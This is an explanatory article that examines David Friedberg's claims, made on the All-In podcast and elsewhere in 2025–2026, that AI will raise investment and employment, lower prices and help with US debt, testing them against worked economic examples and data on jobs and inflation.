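# David Friedberg on AI, falling prices, economic growth and US government debt

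## Who is David Friedberg and what does he say AI will do to the economy?

David Friedberg is an American entrepreneur and investor who has spent most of his career applying software and biology to farming. After an early job at Google, he founded the Climate Corporation, which used weather data to insure and advise farmers, and in 2013 he sold it to Monsanto for about $1 billion. He now runs Ohalo, which breeds new crop varieties. He also advises Donald Trump as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He is best known as one of the four hosts of All-In, a weekly podcast about business, technology and politics.

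On the podcast, Friedberg says AI will make work so productive that investment and employment will grow while most things get cheaper. He also says the US government is borrowing its way into a "death spiral". The two claims are slightly at odds, but AI might make the economy grow enough to carry the debt.

### The other hosts and their interests

Friedberg develops these ideas in conversation with three friends, and none of the four is neutral on AI. Friedberg starts and funds technology companies, so he stands to gain if more money flows into startups. The others said a lot about their own positions in an episode from the end of May 2025, which also has the fullest version of Friedberg's argument. Speak AI has a machine transcript of the episode, titled *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside*.

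Jason Calacanis invests in startups at their earliest stage and was an early backer of Uber. He is optimistic about young companies, and said he now regularly sees startups reach $1 million of revenue per employee, when the goal used to be $250,000. But he also presses the issue of lost jobs harder than the other hosts do, and he repeatedly brought up drivers.

Chamath Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive, runs the investment firm Social Capital. That week he had announced a deal to build a one-gigawatt data center in Arizona, and he also has an AI software company, which then employed about 30 people. He argued that growth depends on electricity, so Washington must make sure new power supplies keep coming. He may well be right, but his own data center would also need that power.

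David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency at the time, and he spent part of the episode defending the administration's tax and spending bill. In December 2025 he used the show to reject a New York Times report that accused him of conflicts of interest. According to Spoken Goods' *OpenAI's Code Red, Sacks vs New York Times, New Poverty Line?* (2025), he argued that government service had cost him money. He gave up the czar's job in March 2026 but stayed on as co-chair of the advisory council that Friedberg sits on. His 2025 claims that AI will boost growth and improve the government's finances therefore come from an official promoting the administration's bill. In the later episodes he speaks as an outside adviser who is still friendly to the administration.

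### The argument, link by link

The May 2025 discussion started from a warning by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within a few years. Calacanis asked Friedberg whether machines would do most driving jobs in five to ten years. Friedberg said he wouldn't look at it that way and asked his co-hosts to think like investors.

His argument begins with productivity, or output per hour of work. If a better oven lets a baker make 80 loaves in an eight-hour day instead of 40, her productivity has doubled. Friedberg said that a software engineer with AI tools could produce "call it twenty, fifty times" as much software as before. Programmers were already using such tools in 2025, so his claim that they increase output was based on observation. But he gave no measurement for the multiple, which was a round number he picked to make the point.

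Friedberg then argued that AI would increase investment. A company that gets far more software for the same salary earns a higher return on its money, and higher returns, he said, lead people to invest more. He expected more venture capital to go into startups, even though one person could now build what used to take a team. He inferred this from earlier technologies, going back to "the first technology of the caveman", and argued that people who get a better tool use it to do more.

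Friedberg predicted that more investment would then create more work and a bigger economy. He pointed to farm workers who moved into factories, and he thinks something similar will happen again. He called the new jobs "an inevitability". Calacanis objected that AI is moving much faster than the industrial revolution did. Friedberg agreed, but replied, "The velocity is greater, but the benefit will be faster." This partly answers the objection, but it assumes that the benefit will reach the people who lose their jobs, or at least reach them in time. A driver who loses work gets little help from an industry that starts hiring five years later.

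Friedberg infers that AI and robots will make much of what people buy today cheap enough for nearly everyone, as mass production did for tables and clothes. Before factories, he said, these were handmade, and many people could not afford them. He introduced his example of the cost of everything falling by half with "let's assume", so the figure is best read as an illustration, not a forecast.

If prices fall and incomes hold up, people can buy more or work less, and Friedberg expects some of both. He predicted that people will work less than thirty hours a week and earn more than they do now, and pointed to the long decline in working hours since the farm era. That decline is real, but it doesn't show how far hours will fall. His prediction also depends on wages keeping their value as hours shrink, which someone worried about AI and jobs would doubt.

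The steps are also in tension in a way that Friedberg did not discuss in that episode. If every software company gets the same AI tools, each can make its product for a fraction of the old cost, so they undercut each other and the price of software drops. Customers benefit, but the companies' returns fall back, and those high returns were the reason to invest more. Friedberg's argument requires both high returns to attract capital and low prices to spread the benefit. Both can happen, but the high returns would probably come first, and the amount of investment depends on how long they last.

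He came close to describing that sequence in April 2026, in an interview with Chris Williamson on the podcast *Modern Wisdom*, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed. He said every technology starts out concentrated, with a few people making a lot of money, and then spreads. His example was Cisco, which makes equipment that directs internet traffic. He said people once feared it would control everything, but it didn't. He thought AI was already going the same way, since people could run good free models on a computer at home. He doubted that owners of giant data centers would end up with a monopoly, or that data centers would have much to do with the eventual benefits. This is odd, because his argument relies on a flood of new investment, and much of the AI money has gone into data centers. But capital could instead flow into thousands of small businesses, which seems to be what he has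 in mind.

In 2025 Friedberg had talked mostly about companies hiring more people, but in the interview he also asked why ordinary people should not own the robots and earn the money themselves. Someone might keep a robot in the garage and tell it to make custom bicycles, and it would order the parts, build the bikes and ship them to customers. Williamson objected that this takes more initiative than getting a job at a new firm nearby, and that some people would not have enough. Friedberg answered that everyone has that initiative, but schools, employers and governments have trained it out of them. For this hopeful view, he cited the number of Americans who earn a living from Etsy shops, TikTok and podcasts, but those are people who succeeded, so they are weak evidence about everyone else.

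### Falling prices and "deflation"

Friedberg describes the effect of AI on prices as "deflationary". Deflation is a fall in the general level of prices. If the same shopping costs a household $50,000 one year and $49,000 the next, that is deflation of 2 percent. Deflation differs from disinflation, in which prices still rise, but more slowly than before. For example, the $50,000 of shopping might rise to $52,000 in the first year, an increase of 4 percent, and then to $53,040 in the second, an increase of 2 percent.

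A cheaper cup of coffee is neither of these things, because rent and insurance can rise by more and leave the household with a bigger total bill. Friedberg switches between a fall in some prices and a fall in all prices without saying so. He spoke of a "deflationary effect in the cost of food", which concerns one group of goods, only a minute or so after imagining a fall in the price of everything. Evidence that food will get cheaper doesn't establish that prices will fall overall.

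In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes the US Congress's official budget forecasts, predicted disinflation, meaning that prices would keep rising but more slowly. It expected consumer prices to rise 2.7 percent that year and inflation to ease to 2 percent by 2030 (Fortune, 2026).

### The debt warning

Friedberg's other regular theme, the federal debt, is much gloomier. He fears that the government will have to borrow more and more just to pay interest on what it already owes. His nickname when he talks about the debt is "Doctor Doom", which he gave himself, according to Lobstercast's *Debt Spiral or NEW Golden Age* (2026).

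Friedberg's confidence in AI has not stopped him from worrying about the deficit. In the May 2025 episode, Sacks wanted more spending cuts but put most of his hope in tax policy and AI to raise growth, and Palihapitiya said that all of them were converging on growth as the way out. Friedberg said the country would not escape its deficit without changes to spending, "barring a massive increase in GDP". AI might bring about that increase, but he would not count on it: "I don't think anyone knows how much the GDP is gonna grow." Calacanis reminded Friedberg that he had once offered to "shut up about the deficit" in return for a really great energy policy, which suggests that he takes the growth route seriously.

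About forty minutes earlier, Friedberg had called it "an almost certainty" that more capital would flow in and the economy would grow. This doesn't contradict the later remark, since someone can be sure the economy will grow without knowing by how much. But the amount matters for the debt, because a little extra growth would help without solving the problem.

GDP, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything a country produces in a year. Nominal GDP uses that year's prices, while real GDP removes the effect of price changes to track the amount produced. If an island makes only bread, and one year it bakes 100 loaves and sells them at $4 each, its nominal GDP is $400. If the next year it bakes 110 loaves and the price drops to $3.80, its nominal GDP is $418. Real GDP has grown by 10 percent, in line with the number of loaves, but nominal GDP has grown by only 4.5 percent because each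 loaf sells for less.

The islanders are better off. But if their government has borrowed money, it owes a fixed number of dollars, and the dollar value of the economy has grown less than half as much as bread production. Friedberg's hopes for cheap goods and an escape from the debt are therefore harder to reconcile than they first appear.

The CBO's February 2026 forecast put real growth at 2.2 percent in 2026 and 1.8 percent a year after that, which gives an idea of how much growth Friedberg would need to find. Another Fortune article (2026) put nominal growth at 3.9 percent in 2026 and 3.8 percent in 2027. The real and nominal figures may not cover the same twelve months, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to what rising prices add. In the May 2025 episode, Sacks repeated a remark he attributed to Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, that if AI were strong enough to put 10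 or 20 percent of knowledge workers out of a job, the economy would have to be growing by something like 10 percent a year. Friedberg agreed and said this would mean more income for everyone. Nobody on the show was forecasting 10 percent, but that rate is several times the official figure and gives some sense of the kind of economy they were imagining.

### Has his view changed?

The main statements run from May 2025 to August 2026. The arguments about investment and prices, and the caution about GDP, date from the end of May 2025. On 13 February 2026, two days after the CBO published its forecast, the hosts discussed it in a segment that All-In (2026) titled "CBO report: Death spiral, growth opportunity, or golden age?" The *Modern Wisdom* interview, which included the discussion of robots in garages, followed on 13 April. In August 2026 the show returned to AI and jobs, the bond market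 and government spending over several episodes, but the short summaries on the All-In website don't make clear who held which view.

The direction of Friedberg's argument stayed the same between May 2025 and April 2026, but he became more open about the dangers of the transition. He told Williamson that "too much change too fast" could break the social order, and that the world was probably in that phase now. He also thought that people in the West were more afraid than people in China because they had more to lose. In 2025 he had mostly blamed such fears on journalists and people seeking power.

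Republicans did badly in the November 2026 midterm elections, and voters were angry about the cost of living. *Silicon Valley Podcast Hosts Try to Understand Why Regular People Are Mad* (Koebler, 2026) is a scathing account of the hosts' post-election episode. Sacks blamed a "narrative around affordability" and said the economy was "quite good". Palihapitiya wanted wage earners to feel more ownership of the economy, and Calacanis proposed that people below a certain income should pay no tax. Koebler replied with survey data showing that more than half of Americans could not afford to save for the future or build an emergency fund. It is unclear whether the election changed Friedberg's mind, but the savings he expects from AI had not yet reached most household budgets.

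## Will AI create more work than it removes?

Friedberg argues that AI will create more jobs because it raises the return on invested capital, which is what a business earns on the money it invests. In the All-In episode of 31 May 2025, he asked whether a chief executive whose engineers had become 20 to 50 times as productive would fire 80 percent of them. He thought not, because the return on each salary would have jumped. He compared making "20 times on your money" with making two times, and said the extra investment would create "far more jobs".

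His main precedent is the move from farms to factories. Before the industrial revolution, he said, 60 percent of Americans worked in agriculture. An economy can lose most of its farm jobs without running out of work, but that is little reassurance to a software engineer who wants to keep her own job. When machines let each farmer grow far more food, people could eat only so much more of it, and farm employment collapsed. The new jobs came from other industries over more than a century, and often went to the farmhands' children.

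### How many engineers?

Whether engineers lose their jobs as farmhands did depends on how much more software people buy when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If a 1 percent price cut raises sales by 1.5 percent, the elasticity is 1.5.

The following calculation is not Friedberg's, and its numbers are only assumptions. Suppose AI lets each engineer produce 20 times as much, and competition cuts the price of software to a twentieth. If the elasticity, e, stays constant as the price falls, customers buy 20^e times as much software. Since each engineer produces 20 times as much, the number of engineers changes by a factor of 20^e ÷ 20, or 20^(e−1). The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a 50-fold gain, the top of Friedberg's range.

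| Elasticity (e) | Software bought after a 20-fold gain | Engineers needed for every 100 before | Engineers needed after a 50-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 times as much | 22 | 14 |
| 1 | 20 times as much | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 89 times as much | 447 | 707 |

The same tool could therefore cut employment in the profession by more than three-quarters or more than quadruple it. A larger productivity gain makes either outcome more extreme but doesn't determine which one occurs.

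In this example, total spending on software changes by the same factor as the number of engineers. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers would have to spend about 4.5 times as much on software. Sacks argued in February 2026 that there was plenty of room for this. According to a summary of All-In's *Software Stocks Implode* (2026), he said that information technology makes up about 5 percent of the average Fortune 500 company's costs, and that companies had never been able to find enough programmers. If all of that 5 percent went to software, a 4.5-fold increase would bring software spending to about 22 percent of today's costs, which is easier to imagine at a bank than at a supermarket chain.

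Friedberg's calculation also leaves out the cost of the AI. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text, and Palihapitiya said in the February episode that some of his engineers were running up very large bills. In All-In's *Pope vs AI, Anthropic's Digital God, AI Job Loss Narrative Flips* (2026), he passed on a story about a very large company that wanted AI to save it $1 billion. Six months later it had spent $200 million on tokens and gained little from it. The story is second-hand, but if such bills are common, the return on an engineer is well below what her output alone suggests.

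A company can earn a very high return on its existing engineers and still lose money by hiring another. Suppose it has 20 projects worth $1 million each, and an engineer who costs $200,000 a year can finish one a year. The company employs 20 engineers and makes five times what it spends on them. With AI, one engineer can finish all 20 projects in a year, and the company makes 100 times her salary. If its remaining ideas are worth only $100,000 altogether, it would lose money by employing a second engineer, so the other 19 lose their jobs.

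Some companies have far more than 20 good ideas, and Friedberg could reply that most do. But Calacanis described something closer to the example in the February episode. His firm of about 20 people had used AI agents to build, in 30 days, all the software it had wanted for ten years. It was getting more done every week without adding staff. One agent made podcast clips, which the firm had expected to be a full-time job.

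### Drivers, graduates and whole jobs

In May 2025, Calacanis had accepted that there might be more code to write, but he thought demand for driving was inelastic: "There's not gonna be more driving to be done." Friedberg conceded that some of today's jobs would not make sense in the future, but said the benefits would also arrive faster. He pointed out that Uber's drivers had done other work before Uber existed, and that they switched because driving paid more and gave them more control over their time. But those drivers chose to leave their old jobs for a better offer, and a driver who loses work to a robotaxi may not have one.

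Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist whose former firm was an early backer of Uber, gave a stronger answer when he sat in for Friedberg on 29 May 2026. He doubted that a fully automated taxi service would make economic sense, and expected people to use taxis much more as they gave up owning cars. Humans might do only half of the driving, but if the number of trips doubled, there would be as many drivers as before. This at least answers Calacanis's point about demand, though it depends on taxi services continuing to need humans for half of the driving.

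Palihapitiya was more concerned about new graduates. He said in the 2025 episode that companies used to give graduates their routine tasks, but that with AI the existing staff could manage without hiring them. He thought this was good for companies but would create "a tough job market for new grads" at established firms. He advised graduates to learn the tools and join a younger company or start one. His own firm later took on more interns each quarter than it had full-time engineers, but 400 people applied for the places in one quarter.

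Sacks thought AI might help beginners most, since a coding assistant could make an entry-level programmer five or ten times better. He also expected a booming economy to create jobs for graduates. He admitted that nobody knew yet how it would turn out, and Palihapitiya agreed. Friedberg did not discuss graduates. His argument applies to them only if new companies start hiring beginners about as fast as old ones stop.

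Sacks largely agreed with Friedberg and mainly argued that whole jobs are hard to automate. A salesperson finds customers, negotiates contracts, helps with installation and reports back on the product, and AI might do only some of this. He made exceptions for drivers and basic customer support. Calacanis replied that a roomful of startup founders had just told him AI wrote better job descriptions than a recruitment consultant could. That might be only a third of a consultant's job. But if AI does a third of the work of three consultants, two can do the rest, and the other keeps her job only if clients want more recruiting.

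Mass job losses don't require fast growth, although Friedberg also accepted the argument Sacks attributed to Nadella that they would require growth of about 10 percent a year. If 100 people make $10 million worth of software, and AI lets 80 of them make the same amount, 20 people lose their jobs and output stays the same. Output grows only if the company expands or the 20 find other productive work, and the hosts were arguing about whether that would happen.

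### The job-loss story "flips"

By the episode of 29 May 2026, Sacks felt that events had proved him right. Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had softened their warnings about lost jobs. David Solomon, the head of Goldman Sachs, had written in the *New York Times* that AI would automate 25 percent of working hours, not eliminate 25 percent of jobs. But all three had reasons to sound optimistic. Palihapitiya noted that the AI companies' tone had changed just when they needed to sell shares to the public, and Calacanis suggested that Solomon might want their banking business. A change of tone among executives is poor evidence of whether AI will add or remove jobs.

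Sacks had some better evidence. Unemployment was low at 4.3 percent, though it had been as low as 3.4 percent in 2023. Job postings for software engineers had risen 15 percent in a year to a three-year high, even though AI was by then writing most of the code. He also said that programmers had submitted 1.1 billion changes to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in the past month, compared with 1 billion in the whole previous year.

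That is roughly a 13-fold increase in the rate. If the number of engineers had risen by 15 percent over the same period, and prices had fallen in line with productivity, the elasticity would be only slightly above 1. This estimate is very crude because job postings don't always lead to hires, and an AI agent can make hundreds of trivial code changes in an afternoon. But a modest increase in hiring alongside a huge increase in code is far from the 4.5-fold growth in the table.

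Calacanis responded by citing layoffs, including 8,000 at Meta and half the staff of the payments company Block. Sacks called these anecdotes and said Calacanis was ignoring the jobs that companies were creating. Palihapitiya thought big technology companies had hired too many people and were using AI as an excuse. Calacanis agreed that this explained the cuts in the first few years after the pandemic, but said it didn't explain the latest ones.

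The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. Calacanis also expected the economy to grow overall and thought startups would provide most of the new work. He complained that the others were too relaxed about a transition he expected to be "extremely painful". Sacks was right that new jobs should count against lost ones, but a net gain in jobs doesn't help the people who lose out.

### What if people have enough?

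Nine months after calling new jobs an inevitability, Friedberg raised a more basic problem with his own argument in the episode of 28 February 2026. The show released the passage two days later as a clip, All-In's *David Friedberg* (2026). The published summaries paraphrase most of what he said but agree on the outline. He suggested that people want their standard of living to improve by about 10 percent a year, then asked whether there was a limit to how much they could consume. If AI raised production beyond that limit, he said, the usual economic models would break down. He added that knowledge work "may also be a transitory phenomenon" that existed only between the arrival of computers and the arrival of AI.

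A limit on demand would weaken the first step of the investment argument. Suppose an engineer costs $200,000 a year and produces software that sells for $400,000, which is Friedberg's "two times". If AI multiplies her output by 20, that output would be worth $8 million at the old price. But if customers want only three times as much software, the company can sell at most $1.2 million worth at that price. She can produce that much in less than two months, so any additional engineers would be producing software that customers don't want.

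When only one industry has met demand for its products, workers can move to another, as the farmhands did. Factories could hire them because most households still wanted more clothes and furniture. If people had enough of almost everything, displaced workers would have nowhere to go, although people might share the remaining work by working shorter hours.

Friedberg's 10 percent a year is the growth in consumption he thinks people want, not the most they could consume, so it allows only a rough comparison with productivity growth. At that rate, consumption takes about 31 years to grow 20-fold. If AI made the whole economy 20 times as productive in only ten years, consumption would have grown about 2.6-fold, and producing that much would take 13 percent of the original labor.

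People probably won't reach such a limit soon. Gurley said that real wages had risen 8- to 10-fold since 1891, or less than 2 percent a year, so most people have never come close to the improvement Friedberg had in mind. People with enough furniture also want other things. In the same February episode, Friedberg was excited about a trial that aims to restore sight by making old cells young again, and people seem unlikely to lose interest in that.

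People may be more likely to run out of money than out of things they want. Earlier in the February episode, the hosts discussed a fictional scenario by Citrini Research in which companies use AI to cut staff and then lose their customers, because people without wages stop spending. Sacks distrusted the piece, partly because one of its authors ran a fund that had bet against companies named in it. But the mechanism is at least coherent, and it would hurt the return on investment just as much as Friedberg's limit would.

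### The employment data

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. Within each age group, they compared employment in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks with employment in less exposed ones. They found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with that of workers the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

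The gap has widened. The original version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, from August 2025, put it at 13 percent, and by that November Brynjolfsson and colleagues had raised the estimate to 16 percent. Both estimates account for changes that affect a whole company, so a bad year at one employer should not be mistaken for an effect of AI.

These percentages measure a gap between two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. If employment in both groups started at 100 and the less exposed group grew to 110, a 19 percent gap would put the exposed group at about 89. If the less exposed group grew to 130, the same gap would put the exposed group at about 105, so employment would have grown in both.

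Even so, the pattern fits Palihapitiya's prediction about graduates better than Sacks's hope that AI would help beginners most. One possible reason, given in a passage of the paper quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), is that AI is better at replacing knowledge from books, which young workers have more of, than the tricks people pick up through experience. The declines were also concentrated in jobs where AI automates the work, while jobs where it helps people work grew strongly. Friedberg's engineer is meant to be in the second group, but a company can use the same coding tool to help a senior engineer and avoid hiring a junior one.

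Overhiring at technology companies, which Palihapitiya blamed for layoffs, can't explain all of this, because the result held when the economists left those companies out. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they also argued that higher interest rates were not a good explanation for such a disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings early, descriptive indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they allow for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI, and that the pattern is stronger in the ADP records than in national surveys.

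Friedberg expected companies to hire more of the people AI makes more productive, but young workers in occupations exposed to AI have fallen behind. AI may still be creating work elsewhere. Sacks attributed hundreds of thousands of jobs to the construction of data centers and power plants, though many of those jobs will end when construction does.

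## Will AI make most goods and services cheaper?

Friedberg tells people who fear losing income to AI that they will need less of it. In the All-In episode of 31 May 2025, he said that if the cost of everything fell by half, someone who works 60 hours a week could work 30 and live just as well. His main example was restaurant food. He said robots would halve the price of a meal by removing its labor cost, and he imagined an $8 latte dropping to $2.

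### The latte and the 30-hour week

A drop from $8 to $2 is a 75 percent cut, so the latte is a much bolder example than the meal. A rough calculation, using assumed figures rather than Friedberg's, suggests that robot baristas alone could not achieve either cut. Restaurants often aim to keep labor at about 30 percent of sales, which would be $2.40 of an $8 latte. If a café replaced all its staff with free robots and passed on the whole saving, the latte would cost $5.60. The café would also have to cut all its other costs, including rent, milk and machines, by 29 percent to sell the latte for $4, or by 64 percent to sell it for $2.

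Friedberg could reply that those other costs are partly wages too, and that robots could also pick the coffee, milk the cows and drive the trucks. Suppose labor makes up 60 percent of the price, counting back to the farm. If AI replaced every paid worker along the way and did the work for free, the latte would cost $3.20, which is less than half the old price but still more than $2. Most of what remains goes to the owners of land, buildings and equipment.

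Friedberg founded Eatsa, an automated restaurant chain that closed its last restaurants in 2019. Calacanis mentioned it in the episode as one of several attempts to automate restaurants. Friedberg thought the technology had since improved. He said a company could now train a camera-guided robot to do a repetitive kitchen task and install it within weeks, whereas a startup would once have spent years on custom programming.

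Even if prices did halve, working hours would halve only if hourly pay stayed the same. Someone who now works 60 hours a week at $20 an hour and spends all $1,200 could buy the same things for $600, or 30 hours of work. If pay fell to $15 an hour, that would take 40 hours, and at $10 it would take 60, the same as before. If $400 of the original $1,200 went to a fixed mortgage payment, which wouldn't fall with prices, the worker would still need $800 a week, or 40 hours at the old wage.

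Pay is the weak point in Friedberg's argument for a shorter working week, because his latte gets cheaper by eliminating the barista's wages. A nurse whose salary hasn't changed benefits fully from the cheaper coffee, but the barista has lost an income and must find another job that pays about as well. The shorter week therefore depends on his argument that AI will create plenty of work, so it isn't a separate reason not to worry about jobs.

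### Cheap energy and robot-built houses

In April 2026, Friedberg went further, predicting in a *Modern Wisdom* interview that everyone would be "vacationing in Hawaii, working 10 hours a week" (The Singju Post's transcript, *The Future is Epic*, 2026). For someone who now works 40 hours a week to buy the same things with 10 hours' pay, prices would have to fall by three-quarters relative to hourly pay.

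He expected much of this to come from fusion, which releases energy by joining atomic nuclei. He said Americans pay 15 to 40 cents for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, and fusion could bring that down to 1 cent. With energy that cheap, 100 robots might build a 10,000-square-foot mansion for "close to nothing".

Friedberg said that AI was helping to control the magnetic fields that hold the hot fuel in place in fusion machines, and that Chinese researchers had kept the fuel stable for 30 minutes. But he acknowledged that these machines still used more energy than they produced, and he was unsure whether useful fusion was a decade away. Cheap generation also wouldn't remove the cost of getting power to a house. If wires and other delivery costs make up half of a 15-cent price, fusion at 1 cent would bring the total down to 8.5 cents. That would save 43 percent, compared with 93 percent if the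 whole price fell to 1 cent.

Williamson touched on a problem with the free mansion when he said, "Get the land." If a house costs $800,000 and the land accounts for $500,000 of that, free construction would cut the price by at most 37.5 percent, and buyers might then use the money they saved to outbid each other for the plot. Robots could help by making it easier to build taller or to live farther from work, but they couldn't give everyone a home near the same Hawaiian beach.

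### Deflation that leads to expansion

Friedberg also discussed deflation in the All-In episode of 24 April 2026, though he was largely paraphrasing Kevin Warsh, then a candidate to chair the US Federal Reserve. According to Summify's machine-made summary, *SpaceX-Cursor Deal, SaaS Debt Bomb, New Apple CEO, SPLC Indictment*, Warsh had told a hearing that AI would bring unprecedented productivity growth and some disruption to jobs. Video Highlight's summary adds that companies could expand the economy by putting the money they save on software into growth. It is unclear whether this last point was Warsh's or Friedberg's.

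The hosts were discussing business software. Suppose AI lets a company replace a program that costs $1 million a year with one it builds itself for $200,000. The company can spend the remaining $800,000 on something else, but the software supplier has lost $1 million of sales, so total spending hasn't changed. The economy grows only if the supplier's former staff go on to produce something else that people want. Meanwhile, the supplier may be in serious trouble, especially if it has borrowed heavily. The hosts' example was Medallia, a customer-survey company with $3 billion of debt, whose owner was reportedly about to hand it over to its creditors.

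Warsh's forecast was also milder than Friedberg's, in which prices halve. Employ America's *fedviews and fedspeak monitor* (2026) described Warsh's view as being that productivity growth leads to disinflation, or slower inflation. Other speakers in the debate over Fed policy resisted even that view.

The Fed also influences whether AI brings outright deflation, because it aims for inflation of 2 percent a year. If AI started to lower overall prices, the Fed would probably cut interest rates to push them back up. People could still get richer. A latte takes half as much work to buy if it stays at $8 while hourly pay rises from $20 to $40, or if it drops to $4 while pay stays at $20. Friedberg's claim makes most sense as a prediction about how long people must work to buy things, so rising prices alone don't disprove it.

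### Why health care, college and rent got dearer

Technology has been improving for decades, but some of the biggest household bills have kept growing. Williamson showed Friedberg a chart of US prices since 2000. Overall prices had risen by about 74 percent. Toys and televisions had become more than 50 percent cheaper, while health care and education had gone up by about 200 percent. The contrast is real, although part of the fall in television prices is a statistical adjustment for better screens.

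Friedberg blamed the government. It lends students money without checking whether the college is good, the degree will pay or the price is reasonable, so he thought colleges could keep raising tuition without anyone refusing to pay. He argued similarly about Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programs, which he said didn't negotiate. For housing, he put more weight on regulation. He thought cars, clothes and software had stayed affordable because the government neither paid for them nor distorted their markets.

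Cars are an awkward example for Friedberg's account, since governments regulate their safety and emissions in great detail, but health care abroad is a bigger problem. Williamson replayed a clip in which he had shown the chart to Senator Bernie Sanders, who replied that the US probably spends three times as much per person on health care as Britain. The comparison is relevant, though Williamson thought Sanders had dodged the question. The British government pays for most of the country's health care, so government money isn't enough on its own to make care expensive. Friedberg's narrower complaint, that the US government pays without bargaining hard over the price, fits the comparison better.

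The economist William Baumol offered a different explanation in the 1960s, now known as Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet takes as many musicians and as many minutes to play as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they will find other jobs. Suppose a factory worker makes 10 televisions a week, a music teacher gives 40 lessons, and each earns $1,000. The labor cost is $100 per television and $25 per lesson. If the factory becomes ten times as productive and both wages double, the labor cost of a television falls to $20, but the labor cost of a lesson doubles to $50, which raises the price of lessons without any subsidy or regulation.

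Pet health care provides a useful test, because owners pay most of the bills and pets have no equivalent of Medicare. The economists Einav, Finkelstein and Gupta, in *Is American Pet Health Care (Also) Uniquely Inefficient?* (2017), found that spending on pets' health had grown rapidly, much as spending on human health had. This suggests that government money isn't the only cause, but it doesn't settle the matter, because they measured spending rather than prices. Both explanations can also be true. Student loans, for example, could easily make a labor-intensive college education even more expensive.

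Under either explanation, it is harder for AI to halve the cost of everything. If Friedberg is right, a hospital that saves money with AI can keep the savings, because the government will still pay the old price. His account of the past therefore implies that AI won't make health care or college much cheaper until the rules change. If Baumol is right, AI could help a lot by making doctors and teachers more productive, but whatever still needs a person will become more expensive as wages rise.

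Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, developed this last point with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They argued that tasks that are essential but hard to improve can hold back the whole economy, however good machines become at the rest. For example, if a medical visit costs $100 and AI does $60 worth of the work for free, the other $40 might pay for a nurse to examine the patient. No further improvement in the AI can bring the price below $40, and if nurses' wages double, the visit costs $80, only 20 percent less than it did originally. Friedberg would expect robots to take over the nurse's part as well. They may, but until they do, the nurse's pay limits how far the price can fall.

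### Would abundance benefit every country?

Friedberg thinks the gains will spread across borders too. Near the end of the May 2025 discussion, he challenged the idea that countries are in a race for AI, and asked who had won the industrial revolution or the internet race. He said businesses in many countries had benefited from both and would benefit from AI in the same way. He also said that if AI made resources less scarce, countries would have less to fight over.

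Sacks, whose job at the time included helping the US win that race, agreed that it had no finish line but said countries would compete anyway. He said AI will run the drones and robots of future armies, so neither the US nor China can risk letting the other get far ahead. Friedberg suggested that nuclear weapons had kept the peace. Sacks replied that nuclear technology had stopped advancing, which made arms control possible, whereas in AI a lead of even six months could be a major advantage. He said governments put power ahead of prosperity when the two conflict.

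They also disagreed about what winning would mean. Sacks said the US would be winning if American technology had 80 or 90 percent of the world market, and in big trouble if China had 80 percent. Friedberg said market share wouldn't matter if the market grew tenfold. If American companies had 80 percent of a $100 billion market, and it grew to $1 trillion while their share fell to 20 percent, their sales would rise from $80 billion to $200 billion. Friedberg would call that a success, but Sacks would worry about the $800 billion going to everyone else.

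Friedberg is right that consumers can benefit from an industry their own country doesn't lead. Americans got cheap televisions even though other countries made most of them. But the industrial revolution is a poor example of abundance bringing peace. Its benefits did spread, but the countries that industrialized first had already used their steamships and guns to conquer much of the world.

In April 2026, a few weeks into the US war with Iran, Friedberg asked Williamson whether America would need to fight Iran if it cared less about oil. It might not need to if fusion works, but the war came before fusion and made energy much more expensive.

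### Prices in late 2026

US consumer prices were still rising in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). The table shows the change from September. Its figure excluding food and energy comes from Cameron's *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* (2026).

| Category | Change in one month |
|---|---|
| All items | +0.4% |
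| Groceries | +0.4% |
| Restaurant meals and other food away from home | +0.5% |
| Shelter | +0.3% |
| Energy | +0.7% |
| Everything except food and energy | +0.3% |

In May 2025 Friedberg had said automation was already helping to bring food inflation down. One month's figures can't show whether he was right, but prices for restaurant meals, his main example, were rising at least as fast as grocery prices.

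Much of the inflation in 2026 came from the war. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that annual inflation rose from 2.4 percent in January to 4.2 percent in May. It also reported that energy prices jumped 10.9 percent in March alone and accounted for more than 60 percent of May's monthly price increase. Annual inflation had eased to 3.7 percent by September, according to EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026). CBS News' *Inflation remained elevated in October, CPI report shows* (2026) explained that October has no annual rate because the 2025 government shutdown left the Labor Department without prices to compare.

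Energy doesn't account for all of the rise in prices. Prices other than food and energy rose by 0.3 percent in October, an annual rate of about 3.7 percent, though expensive fuel also raises the cost of delivering other goods. Tariffs push up the price of imports, but they have less effect on rent, and shelter accounted for more than 30 percent of October's overall increase. AI may be holding some prices down, but any such effect has been too small to offset what is pushing prices up, and the Fed raised interest rates in September.

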